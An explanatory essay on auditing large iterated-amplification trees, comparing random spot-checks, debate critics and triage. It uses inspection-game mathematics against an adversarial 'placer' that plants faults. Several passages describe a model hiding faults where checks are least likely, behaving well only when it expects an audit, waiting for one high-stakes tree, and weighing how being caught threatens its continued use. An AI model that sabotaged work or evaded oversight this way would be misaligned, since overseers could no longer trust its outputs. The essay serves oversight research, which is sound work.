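# Auditing amplification trees too large to read: random checks, debate and model triage compared

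## The tree, the planted fault and the review budget

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train an AI system to answer questions that are too hard for a person to answer or even grade. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers. The trainers then teach the AI to give the combined answer directly, and the next round starts with a better assistant. After enough rounds, a single answer rests on many smaller questions, each resting on smaller ones still. If written out, these questions form the amplification tree, which for a hard question can easily have more nodes than any team of people could read.

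The answer at the top is therefore hard to audit. People can read perhaps a few hundred nodes, and one wrong node, planted where they are unlikely to look, may be enough to spoil the result. There are three main ways to use their reading time. They can read nodes at random. They can let a second AI, rewarded for exposing errors, lead them down one path to the node it objects to. Or they can have a weaker model that they trust read everything and pass on the nodes that look most suspicious. How well each method works depends a good deal on the tree and on what the person who hid the fault knows.

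### Where the tree comes from

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method that uses a human expert H and a learning agent X. H receives a question Q and asks k subquestions. A copy of X answers each one, and H uses the subanswers to answer Q. This team of H and several copies of X is called Amplify^H(X), and X is trained to predict the team's answers. At the start X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X can only learn to answer questions that H can answer unaided. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn. As this repeats, X improves and the team stays a little more capable than X. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it replaces H when generating training data for X.

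In these small experiments, X learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph of 64 vertices, and a hand-coded program split up the questions in place of a person. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of splitting, while that model needed tens of millions of solved questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

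Tracing an answer back through the training rounds produces a tree. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) indexes these rounds by k. In each round, systems X_k answer simpler questions, the user combines their answers into a guess at the hard question, and the guess becomes training data for a stronger system X_{k+1}. If X_0 copies an unaided person perfectly, then X_1 answers like a person with one layer of helpers, X_2 like a person whose helpers have helpers, and X_6 like a tree six levels deep.

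Christiano calls the ideal version of amplification HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, and each copy may consult further copies on the same terms. HCH involves no learning, so it has no imitation errors. It also has no depth limit, but any version people could run has to stop at some depth.

If every node asks b subquestions and the splitting stops after d levels, the bottom level has $b^d$ nodes and the whole tree has

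$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}.$$

Each extra level multiplies the work by roughly b, the number of subquestions per node. If b is ten, three levels give 1,111 nodes, which a patient group could read, but six levels give 1,111,111 and twelve give more than a trillion. This growth is why Christiano and colleagues say that the trained agent, if all goes well, approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

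### One bad step, several wrong answers

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether it has enough vaccine to give everybody over 65 two doses. The top question splits into how many doses the clinic needs and how many it has. Each of those splits into two questions whose answers somebody can look up. A saboteur has changed one of those answers, writing 1,400 people where the register lists 4,100.

| Node | What it had to go on | Answer in the record | True answer | Is its own step sound? |
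|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there enough vaccine? | need 2,800, stock 5,000 | yes | no | yes |
| Doses needed | 1,400 people, 2 doses each | 2,800 | 8,200 | yes |
| Doses in stock | 3,000 and 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | yes |
| People over 65 | the register | 1,400 | 4,100 | **no** |
| Doses per person | the guideline | 2 | 2 | yes |
| First fridge | the stock list | 3,000 | 3,000 | yes |
| Second fridge | the stock list | 2,000 | 2,000 | yes |

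Three of the seven answers are wrong, all because of one wrong step, the register lookup. That node is the planted fault, meaning a node whose own step is wrong. The two wrong answers above it are inherited errors. Their own steps are correct, since 1,400 times two is 2,800 and a stock of 5,000 covers a need of 2,800. A reviewer who checks only whether each answer follows from its subanswers will therefore pass both the top node and the node for doses needed. The same is true of larger trees. A fault at the bottom of a tree six levels deep has six ancestors, any of which may have a wrong answer, and a reviewer who checks them this way will pass all six.

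The reviewer could instead try to answer the node's question afresh. This is hopeless near the top, because the tree is meant for questions that no person can answer unaided. It is feasible one level above the leaves, but in a tree with ten subquestions per node the reviewer has to redo ten lookups, so covering the node and its ten leaves takes as much work as eleven reviews. Common sense might help a little, since a nurse who knows the town could find 1,400 pensioners suspiciously few. But a saboteur who expects people to read for plausibility can pick a wrong number that looks ordinary, so common sense is not a reliable check.

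The fault can also be in a node above the leaves. The node for doses needed could receive 4,100 and 2 and still return 2,800. The top node could split its question badly and leave out the question of whether the vaccine expires before winter. In both cases the nodes below the fault have no errors, and the reviewer has to open the faulty node itself to find the problem.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) specifies how answers move upwards in a system of this kind. Its model can call itself. Each call opens a fresh context containing the subproblem, and the parent receives only the answer, not the working. Yang, Srebro and Li acknowledge that mistakes in subtasks may propagate and corrupt the final answer, but point out that separate contexts partly remedy this, because a child's faulty working cannot leak into its parent or siblings. The fault therefore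 stays in one place, where a reviewer can judge it from a short text, but the parent gets a wrong answer without any working that might arouse suspicion.

A correct answer at the top of the tree is also weak evidence that the work below it is sound. Yang and colleagues trained small models to judge positions in 4×4 Go by reproducing an exact solver's search. A model that wrote the whole search in a single sequence gave the right win-or-lose verdict in 96.9% of 256 test positions, but it gave both the right verdict and a legal, consistent search in only 81.6%. For the recursive version, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a broken search will quite often reach the right one.

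### Trees that exist and trees that could

An auditor can only inspect nodes that were written down. A tree is explicit if a system ran and logged it, and implicit if a model could expand it on request but never wrote it out. Iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues ran it, leaves an implicit tree. Each training example contains only one question and its k subquestions, and the finished agent answers in one step without splitting the question. Christiano and colleagues add that the agent may solve the task in a totally different way from the human's decomposition, perhaps with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole.

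Systems that recurse while running can leave an explicit tree if their operators keep the logs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work on Go, distinguishes the context the model sees at each step from the complete sequence that accumulates across steps. An auditor needs the complete sequence because it includes a child's scratch work, which never enters the parent's context.

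Triage, in which a trusted model scores every node, requires an explicit tree. Writing out an implicit tree first would take a million or so model calls, and at twelve levels nobody could afford that. An adversarial AI that leads the reviewer down a single path (the basic move in debate) works on both kinds of tree. It suits implicit trees rather well, because only the nodes along the path need to be generated.

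To read at random from an explicit tree, the auditor draws node numbers from the log. On an implicit tree, the auditor can start at the top, have the model split the question, roll a ten-sided die to choose a subquestion, and repeat. Six rolls reach a leaf, and every leaf is equally likely. But the model writes these nodes during the inspection, and nothing ties them to the computation that produced the original answer, so a model that had cheated could produce an honest-looking tree. With a log, the fault is already in place before the auditor picks any nodes, so the comparison between strategies is cleanest on an explicit tree.

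### The audit as a game

The placer moves first, taking an honestly computed tree and replacing one node's step with a wrong one. The node's ancestors then recompute honestly from what they receive. The placer knows the full audit procedure, including the budget, the rule for choosing nodes, and which trusted model does the scoring, if there is one, but doesn't know how the auditor's random draws will come out.

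This assumption is pessimistic but probably right. A model trained for many rounds under the same audit may have effectively learned which parts of the tree are checked. An audit that depends on secret rules would also fail once those rules leaked.

The auditor moves second, with a review budget of n nodes. One review opens one node and shows a person its question, its subquestions, the answers that came back, the answer it gave, and any source that a leaf relied on. Machines may read as much as they like, and only human reading counts against n. The score is the detection probability, meaning the chance that a human reads the planted fault and recognises it as wrong. Write v for the faulty node and R for the set of nodes that humans read. The score is then

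$$\Pr[v \in R] \times \Pr[\text{the reader recognises the fault} \mid v \in R],$$

at whichever v suits the placer best.

For now, we set the second factor to 1, which assumes that anyone who reads the fault sees that it is wrong. This is surely too generous, and there is separate evidence on how often people and models miss an error in front of them. The simplification is still useful because the strategies differ mostly in how likely they are to get the fault in front of a person, rather than in how likely the person is to notice it. The score also leaves out whether the fault changes the answer at the top, which depends on how much redundancy the tree has.

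The running example is a tree that starts with one question and splits every question into ten, six times over. It has 1,111,111 nodes, of which 1,000,000 are leaves, so about nine nodes in ten are leaves. One node contains a planted fault, and the auditor can review n = 200 nodes. If each review takes 15 minutes, which is a plausible guess, the budget is 50 hours, or a little over a week's work for one person. Reviewing the whole tree would take that person about 140 working years. The 200 reviews are enough to check roughly one node in 5,600, or 28 complete paths from the top to a leaf.

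### How large are real trees?

The call trees in Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) are much smaller than the amplification tree considered here, and above all much shallower. *Recursive Language Models* stores a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment and lets a model write code that inspects the prompt and calls a language model on pieces of it. Depth 0 allows no sub-calls, depth 1 allows sub-calls to an ordinary model that cannot call anything further, and greater depths let sub-calls make sub-calls of their own. Zhang and colleagues tested depths 0 to 3 and used depth 1 by default. These depths are upper limits, so a run with a limit of 3 may not have reached the third level.

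The number of sub-calls varies widely between models. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model, made hundreds to thousands of sub-calls for a single simple task where OpenAI's GPT-5 made about ten, even with a line added to Qwen3-Coder's instructions asking for restraint. On OOLONG, a benchmark whose answers depend on nearly every line of a long list, Qwen3-Coder averaged 500 sub-calls in its correct runs at depth 1. One logged run, on a list of 3,182 entries, made 382. A depth-1 tree with 500 sub-calls has 501 nodes, and every sub-call sits directly under the root, so a faulty sub-call has exactly one ancestor. An auditor with 200 reviews could read two fifths of the tree.

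It is unclear whether more depth helps. On OOLONG-Pairs, a harder variant of OOLONG that asks for every pair of entries meeting some condition, GPT-5 scored 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3. On plain OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 to 32.0 as depth increased. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's frequent syntax errors, which deeper recursion spreads to the sub-calls.

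Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reran the method at depths 1 and 2 with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Accuracy was lower at depth 2 in three of the four comparisons and unchanged in the fourth. Each condition had a single run of 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 85% to 70% on a simple retrieval task is a difference of only three questions, which is weak evidence. The increase in average time per question on the same task, from 89 seconds to 345, is harder to attribute to chance.

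Recursion depth can understate how far an error travels. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to lay out a long reasoning problem as a graph, with each node depending on earlier ones, and to solve it layer by layer with sub-calls. The model scored 65.6% this way, up from 38.7% on its own. The nominal depth is 1, but the top-level model copies each answer into the prompts of the nodes that depend on it, so one wrong answer can pass through every later layer. Zhang and colleagues evidently saw this danger, since they told the model to check every answer before anything else used it, either by asking again in different words or by testing its sign, range and units.

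The Go searches are more like an amplification tree, because every position can call further positions. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model on shorter searches, which average 34.6 call frames (one frame per subproblem), and tested it on longer ones, which average 316.4. An exact solver produced these searches and the model only had to reproduce them, so these averages don't measure what a model would build on its own. The longer searches average 9,876 tokens, or about 31 tokens per frame, which shows that a record can be long while its nodes stay short.

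An average run of 500 sub-calls is more than two thousand times smaller than the running example's tree of 1,111,111 nodes, and a person could read a good part of most of these smaller trees, or all of some. The running example is a guess about where the practice is heading, with some theoretical support. Yang and colleagues prove that recursion to a fixed depth can do no more than a system that keeps one context and summarises it from time to time, whereas recursion of unlimited depth can solve any problem whose running time is exponential in the length of the context. Developers who want that extra power will have to let their trees grow deeper, but it is unclear whether they will accept the running times that Wang measured.

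## The case for random spot-checks

The simplest way to use 200 reviews on a tree of 1,111,111 nodes is to pick 200 log entries at random and have people read them. This involves no other AI, so the auditor doesn't have to worry about whether a critic is honest or whether the saboteur has learned to fool a trusted model. The saboteur also can't prepare for the selection, because it hasn't been made yet. Every node is equally likely to be picked, so the auditor can calculate the chance of reading the faulty one in advance, without knowing where it is.

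All this depends on keeping the draw secret until the placer has acted. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that public transport ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculated that the frequency of checks was about right for the fare and the fine. One explanation he offers for the shortfall is that the checks weren't purely random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked.

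AI agents can exploit the same weakness. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) prove in *Blindfold* that random audits give an unbiased estimate of an agent's misbehaviour only if the agent cannot tell, before it acts, whether it will be audited. If it can tell, it may misbehave only when nobody is checking, and auditing more often does not make the estimate valid. An explicit tree largely avoids this problem because the auditor can seal the log before randomly choosing which nodes to check. An audit that also responds to warning signs still needs a random part. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends one because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

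### From one fault to thousands

If the tree has N nodes and the auditor reads n different ones at random, the chance of reading a single planted fault is

$$\frac{n}{N} = \frac{200}{1{,}111{,}111} \approx 0.018\%,$$

or about one in 5,556. To raise it to 95%, the auditor would have to read 95% of the tree, which is more than a million reviews. The method does much better on a tree of 501 nodes, like the average Qwen3-Coder run, where the same 200 reviews catch a single fault 40% of the time.

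The odds improve if there are many faults. Suppose k nodes are faulty. Each draw misses all of them with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance that at least one of n draws hits a fault is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^n.$$

This formula allows the same node to be drawn twice, which makes almost no difference when the sample is so small. With 200 reviews, the auditor has a 1.8% chance of catching at least one fault if the tree contains 100, and a 16.5% chance if it contains 1,000. The chance reaches 95% when there are about 16,500 faults, or roughly 1.5% of all nodes.

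The draws also have to be independent, so that the arrangement of the faults makes no difference. Reading 200 neighbouring entries from a random place in the log would be convenient, and would work about as well against a single fault. But a placer who knew about it could put all 16,500 faults next to each other, and the block would then hit them only about 1.5% of the time.

The auditor can also work backwards from a clean sample to an upper limit on the fault rate. If a fraction p of nodes is faulty, all 200 reviews come back clean with probability (1 − p)^200. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/200, or 1.5%. This is an instance of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the fault rate at about 3/n after n clean checks. The limit does not depend on the size of the tree, so 200 clean reviews support the same claim about a tree of a million nodes or a trillion.

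That makes random checks very good at finding ordinary, widespread errors. If a careless model gets 5% of its steps wrong, 200 reviews will find ten bad nodes on average, and the chance of finding none is below one in 10,000. The same property makes random checks useful for measuring how much a triage model misses. But 1.5% of the running example is about 16,700 nodes, so a clean sample is almost no evidence against a single planted fault.

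### Single nodes or whole paths?

The auditor can spend the budget on 28 complete paths instead of single nodes, drawing each path with the same random walk from the top to a leaf that works on implicit trees. The reviewer then sees each question in context and can judge whether the split above it made sense.

A path visits a particular node at depth j with probability 10^(−j), so 28 paths visit it at least once with probability

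$$1-(1-10^{-j})^{28}.$$

| Depth of the fault | Nodes at that depth | 200 random nodes | 28 random paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (top) | 1 | 0.018% | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.018% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.018% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.018% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.018% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.018% | 0.028% |
| 6 (leaf) | 1,000,000 | 0.018% | 0.003% |

Path sampling looks better in six of the seven rows, and far better in some of them, but whoever places the fault chooses the row. Each level gets 28 readings, whether it contains ten nodes or a million, so the safest place to hide a fault is a leaf, where path sampling is about a sixth as likely to catch it as sampling single nodes. The auditor could stretch the budget to nearly 40 paths by reading shared nodes, such as the top one, only once, but a fault at a leaf would still escape more than 99.99% of the time.

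Checking random paths is sensible if the errors are honest mistakes, or if there is reason to think that faults near the top do more harm. Checking random single nodes is better if someone is deliberately placing faults in an explicit tree where all faults are equally harmful.

### Can any other rule beat uniform sampling?

In inspection games, a branch of game theory, an inspector can check only some of what another party does, and that party may gain by breaking the rules. The field began with the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). *Audit Games* (2013) describes a version close to the problem here. A defender who can audit one of several targets commits to a probability of auditing each one, and an adversary who knows these probabilities attacks the target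 that benefits it most.

The same argument applies to the amplification tree, which has 200 audits instead of one. Let p_v be the probability that the auditor reads node v. These probabilities add up to at most n, because the auditor reads at most n nodes. Their average over the N nodes is therefore at most n/N, so at least one node has a probability of n/N or less. If every fault does equal harm, the placer will put the fault in the node with the lowest probability. So no rule can guarantee a detection probability above n/N, and uniform sampling achieves exactly n/N for every node.

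The placer can likewise limit any auditor's chance of detection to n/N by choosing a node uniformly at random. Against that placer, any rule that reads 200 different nodes does equally well. But if the auditor settled on a rule that reads some nodes less often than others, the placer could switch to one of those nodes, so uniform sampling is the auditor's best choice once the placer can respond.

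This is a strong result, but it assumes that the auditor has no information about which nodes are faulty before a person reads them. A critic or triage model that could tell faulty nodes from sound ones, even imperfectly, would provide that information.

The audit's staffing also matters. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. Suppose 400,000 nodes concern chemistry and the team's only chemist has time for 20 reviews. A fault in one of those nodes has a 0.005% chance of being reviewed by someone who can judge it, and a placer who knows the team will put the fault in a chemistry node.

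### Sampling when some faults do more harm

Suppose now that an undetected fault at node v does harm h_v, and that the placer wants to do as much harm as possible. The placer will pick the node where h_v(1 − p_v), the harm multiplied by the chance of escaping, is largest. To make this maximum as small as possible, the auditor should set

$$p_v = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{c}{h_v}\right),$$

choosing the constant c so that the probabilities add up to n. Every node that gets any attention then carries the same expected harm, c. A node that could not do that much harm even with no chance of detection gets no reviews at all.

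For example, suppose a fault in the top three levels, which have 111 nodes, does ten times as much harm as a fault anywhere else. Under the best rule, the auditor reads each of those 111 nodes with a probability of 90%. That takes about 100 reviews, and the auditor spreads the other 100 over the remaining 1,111,000 nodes. The chance of catching a fault at a leaf drops by half, from 0.018% to 0.009%, but the most harm the placer can expect to do falls by a factor of ten. Avenhaus reports the same principle from arms control, where inspectors must put more effort into areas where a violation would benefit the violator more.

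The harm h_v is hard to know, and it doesn't simply follow depth. In the clinic example, a wrong vaccine count at a leaf reversed the answer at the top. An auditor using these weights has to estimate how sensitive the final answer is to each node. A bad estimate could be worse than none, since it would steer reviews away from the nodes that matter.

### Can a tiny chance of detection deter?

A defender of random checks might reply that nobody gets away with it forever. Suppose the placer hides one fault in every tree, and the auditor makes a fresh draw of 200 nodes each time. After T trees, the chance of at least one catch is

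$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^T,$$

which reaches 95% at about 16,600 trees. This is almost the same as the number of faults needed in a single tree, because what counts is essentially the total number of faults that the placer risks, however they are spread out.

Catching a model even once could also have large consequences. A company that catches a human saboteur removes one person, but catching a model gives it reason to distrust every copy of that model and every answer those copies have given. Developers could recheck old trees, retrain the model or stop using it, so a model that cares about staying in use would have a lot to lose by being caught.

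Whether this is enough depends on the size of the stakes on each side. Avenhaus works out the condition for a violator who gains d if the violation goes undetected and loses b if it is detected. Write β for the probability of escaping detection. Obeying the rules pays better when

$$\beta < \frac{1}{1+d/b}.$$

In the running example β is 99.982%, so random checks deter a fault only if the loss from detection is more than 5,550 times the gain from one successful fault. In the tree of 501 nodes, a loss about one and a half times the gain would be enough. Deterrence by random checks is therefore quite plausible for trees of that size, but rather implausible for trees of a million nodes.

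It is also unclear what b would be for a model. If the model only wants to plant faults, the threat of losing future chances to plant them won't deter it, because behaving well would also mean planting none. The threat works only if the model would lose something else it values, or if it is waiting for a bigger opportunity. A model that is waiting may behave perfectly on thousands of unimportant trees and plant its one fault in the tree that matters.

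Heavier penalties can also lead to fewer inspections. In many inspection games, the inspector decides each time whether an inspection is worth the cost, and a heavier penalty makes frequent inspection unnecessary. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI that solves problems and an auditor. Raising the solver's penalty lowers the audit rate, while the probability that the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's own payoffs. An auditor can avoid this problem by announcing a rule and sticking to it. In Avenhaus's model of treaty inspections with occasional false alarms, the inspected state behaves legally in equilibrium if the inspector commits to a suitable rule in advance, but not if the inspector remains free to skip the inspection. For amplification trees, this means keeping up the 200 reviews even after years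 of clean results, when the spending may be hard to justify.

Deterrence also depends on how much danger the placer perceives. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the July 2026 attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face, assumes each agent weighs its hopes of success against the danger it perceives. It keeps these beliefs fixed, but notes that real agents who watched others attack for days without consequences would lower their estimate of the danger. Deterrence would then fade unless some agents were caught and others could see it. With one fault per tree, the auditor first catches a fault after 5,556 trees on average, which gives the placer plenty of time to learn that the danger is small.

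If the auditor cannot check every tree, it may also help to choose trees at random. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) study an employer who inspects a worker on a long project. Random inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly delays breakdowns, and regular inspections are best if it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. Guarding against sabotage seems closer to preventing breakdowns, though the worker in their model is tempted to be lazy rather than to cause harm.

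Random spot-checking doesn't help much if the placer needs to succeed only once. A single fault in a single tree goes unread 99.982% of the time, and anything the auditor might find in the next 16,600 trees comes too late. Even against a placer who keeps going, 16,600 audits at 50 hours of reading each would take more than 400 working years, enough time to read three of these trees in full.

### Low stakes and high stakes

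The deterrence argument therefore works only where people can tolerate many losses before they catch the culprit. In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the average over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The clinic's vaccine order might qualify, since somebody would notice the shortage and order more. Using a tree to decide whether a powerful new AI system is safe to release is high-stakes, because one wrong answer could do irreversible damage.

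Christiano also gives a formal version. Say that no single decision can cost more than h, and that the system makes L decisions before retraining takes account of the results. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

$$hL\sqrt{T}.$$

Since the square root of T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. With L = 1 and a million decisions, the formula allows a total loss on the order of a thousand worst-case decisions. That limit could be acceptable for vaccine orders, but it is useless if one worst-case decision is a catastrophe.

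Random checks fit this picture less well than they seem to. Christiano assumes a training signal that scores decisions correctly, and acknowledges that even then the bound is proven only for simpler learning problems than training neural networks. A random check of a huge tree gives almost no signal about a single planted fault. If the first catch comes after 5,556 trees on average, there is no caught fault to retrain on until then, and the delay L is thousands of decisions long. So the stakes have to be low enough that thousands of wrong answers are tolerable. Christiano also warns that small decisions can add up to a disaster if each does a tiny amount of harm that people don't understand.

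*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies an argument from low stakes to a hypothetical AI agent that does research in a sealed-off datacentre and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. Training keeps the agent's error rate below some limit, but the developers can't tell which errors remain, so they assume the worst about every one. To argue that a run is acceptably safe, they must show that the error rate allows fewer than Z bad actions in it, where Z is the smallest number that could cause an unacceptable outcome.

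By the same test, random checks can protect a tree only if serious harm would take many faults. Two hundred clean reviews are still consistent with up to about 16,700 faulty nodes, so they are reassuring if serious harm would take 20,000 faults. But if ten faults would be enough, a placer who plants exactly ten escapes detection 99.8% of the time. The faults must also not add up from one tree to the next, which is why Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre after every run. They acknowledge that copies of the same system might still coordinate.

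In a high-stakes setting, Z may be one, and Buhl and colleagues say their argument then breaks down. A low error rate is no longer enough, and the developers can't count on retraining to correct a bad action in time. An auditor who can review only 200 nodes in a tree of a million needs a way to locate the fault before choosing what to read.

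## The case for letting an opponent choose the path

One way to locate the fault is to train a critic, a second AI that earns a reward when it leads a human judge to a flaw in the first AI's answer. In the vaccine example, the critic would start at the top of the tree and object that the clinic needs more than 2,800 doses. One level down, it would object to the count of 1,400 people. The judge would then open the register and find 4,100 people, without having to check the fridges.

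A critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones can follow the inherited errors down to the fault, though these errors don't help random checks. If the fault changes every answer above it, exactly one of the ten subanswers is wrong at each level, and these wrong subanswers lead from the top of the tree to the fault.

### One path as evidence about the whole tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a game. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents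 follow a single line of argument until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind, so they never list everything that matters about the two places.

The full case for an answer is a huge tree containing every point and every reply. Irving and colleagues claim that one path through it is evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents choose the path. They compare this to Go, where a beginner can't judge the moves of two professionals but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player. A strong critic would attack the weakest branch it could find, so if that branch is sound, the others probably are too. A random path is much weaker evidence because it wasn't chosen to test the weak branches.

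This argument requires a competent critic. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they acknowledge that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They add that the two agents need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other can't refute.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the search with the example of counting the primes below a large number. Alice states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again and Bob points again, until only one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

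For instance, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15. In fact there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

Alice had to put the extra prime somewhere, and in this case she ends up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge knows that 15 is three times five, and has only had to do four small additions and check one number. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the range would contain about 10^30 numbers, but 100 halvings would be enough. If Alice's total is correct, Bob can't win, because she can answer every challenge truthfully.

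Bob's job is much harder than the judge's. To point to the right half, he has to know how many primes it contains, so he needs to be about as good at counting primes as Alice. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) stress in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the 2018 proposal needs a critic who can tell which subclaim is flawed, and that this may take far more computation than creating the subclaims did.

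### What debate could settle with perfect players

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program to find out how hard a question debate could settle. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can settle only questions it can work out quickly. With one debater, it can also settle questions whose answers have a proof it can check quickly, because the debater can find the proof.

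With two debaters, the program can settle whether Alice has a claim to which Bob has no good reply. Each further round adds another claim or reply, so Alice needs a first claim that leaves her a good answer to every reply Bob could make, and so on. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the program can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. The proof is short because a standard theorem shows how to rewrite any such problem as a chain of alternating claims and replies in which Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes.

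PSPACE includes recursion over an exponentially large tree of moderate depth, and an amplification tree roughly fits that description. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

The theorem assumes optimal play, so Bob never picks the wrong branch. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors, which is why Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should centre on learning, though it grants that the theorem makes it tempting to conclude that people could supervise any AI able to solve PSPACE problems. An auditor, too, mainly needs to know how well debate works when the critic sometimes picks the wrong branch.

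### Six right choices in a row

Suppose the critic picks the right branch with probability p at each level, regardless of how it chose before. To reach a fault d levels down, it has to be right d times in a row, which happens with probability

$$p^d.$$

In the running example d is 6, because a placer facing this critic will put the fault in a leaf. If the auditor holds m independent debates about the same tree, at least one of them reaches the fault with probability

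$$1-\left(1-p^d\right)^m.$$

With 200 reviews, a judge can get through 28 debates by reading all seven nodes on each path, or 200 debates by reading only the last step.

| Chance of the right branch, p | One debate | 28 debates, whole path read | 200 debates, last step read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 53% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 36% | 96% |
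| 0.3 | 0.07% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.1 | one in a million | 0.003% | 0.02% |

The bottom row shows a critic that chooses among the ten branches at random, so it does no better than the random walks used for path sampling. But a critic doesn't have to be much better than this to be useful. The 200 random spot-checks together have a 0.018% chance of reaching the fault, and a single debate matches that when p is about 0.24. At p = 0.5, the debate is almost 90 times as likely to reach the fault as the 200 spot-checks.

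On the other hand, errors build up quickly over six levels. A critic that is right nine times out of ten at each level misses the fault in almost half of all single debates. The levels may also differ in difficulty. If the critic is right 99% of the time at five levels but has to guess at the sixth, its chance of finding the fault falls to just under 10%. The placer therefore needs only one confusing split above the fault, and can look for a leaf that has one.

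The critic's chance of reaching the fault also depends on the tree's shape. A million leaves could sit three levels down if each question had 100 subquestions, or twenty levels down if each had two. With p = 0.9, the critic would reach the fault 73% of the time in the first tree and 12% of the time in the second. In practice, p would probably be lower with 100 branches to choose from, so the real gap is probably smaller. Still, Irving and colleagues think debate works well when questions split into many branches. If a person can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate about the best one needs only two statements, however many destinations there are, whereas an amplification tree needs more levels as the list grows.

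### Why repeating the debate may not help

The 96% in the table assumes that the 200 debates are independent, but 200 debates by the same critic usually aren't. If the fault is in a chemistry node and the critic knows no chemistry, the critic will probably go wrong at the same split every time. A critic that always makes the same choices on the same tree is no more likely to succeed in 200 debates than in one. The placer makes this worse, because a critic may be right half the time on average over all possible faults, but a placer who knows the critic will choose a fault that it tends to miss.

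The auditor could use critics built on different models, which might miss different flaws, or forbid the critic from naming the same node twice. That rule would help a critic that has narrowed the search to a few dozen suspect nodes but can't choose between them. A wrong accusation takes only one review to check, so the auditor can tolerate many of them.

Li and colleagues make the debates independent by having Bob choose the branch by lottery. Bob doesn't need to know which subanswer is wrong. He works out from the structure of the argument how much weight each subanswer should get, and then draws one at random using those weights. If the answer at the top is wrong, each run catches Alice with probability at least

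$$\rho^{-d}.$$

Here ρ is the fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily errors that a sampler would rarely find can flip an answer. Since every run uses a fresh draw, a blind spot can't break this guarantee, and repeated runs help as much as the formula above implies. But ρ can be large. In a conjunctive tree, where the final answer is right only if every node is, ten subquestions per node give ρ = 10, and the guarantee is again one in a million. To do better on such a tree, the critic has to know something about where the fault is.

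### Two servers and a referee

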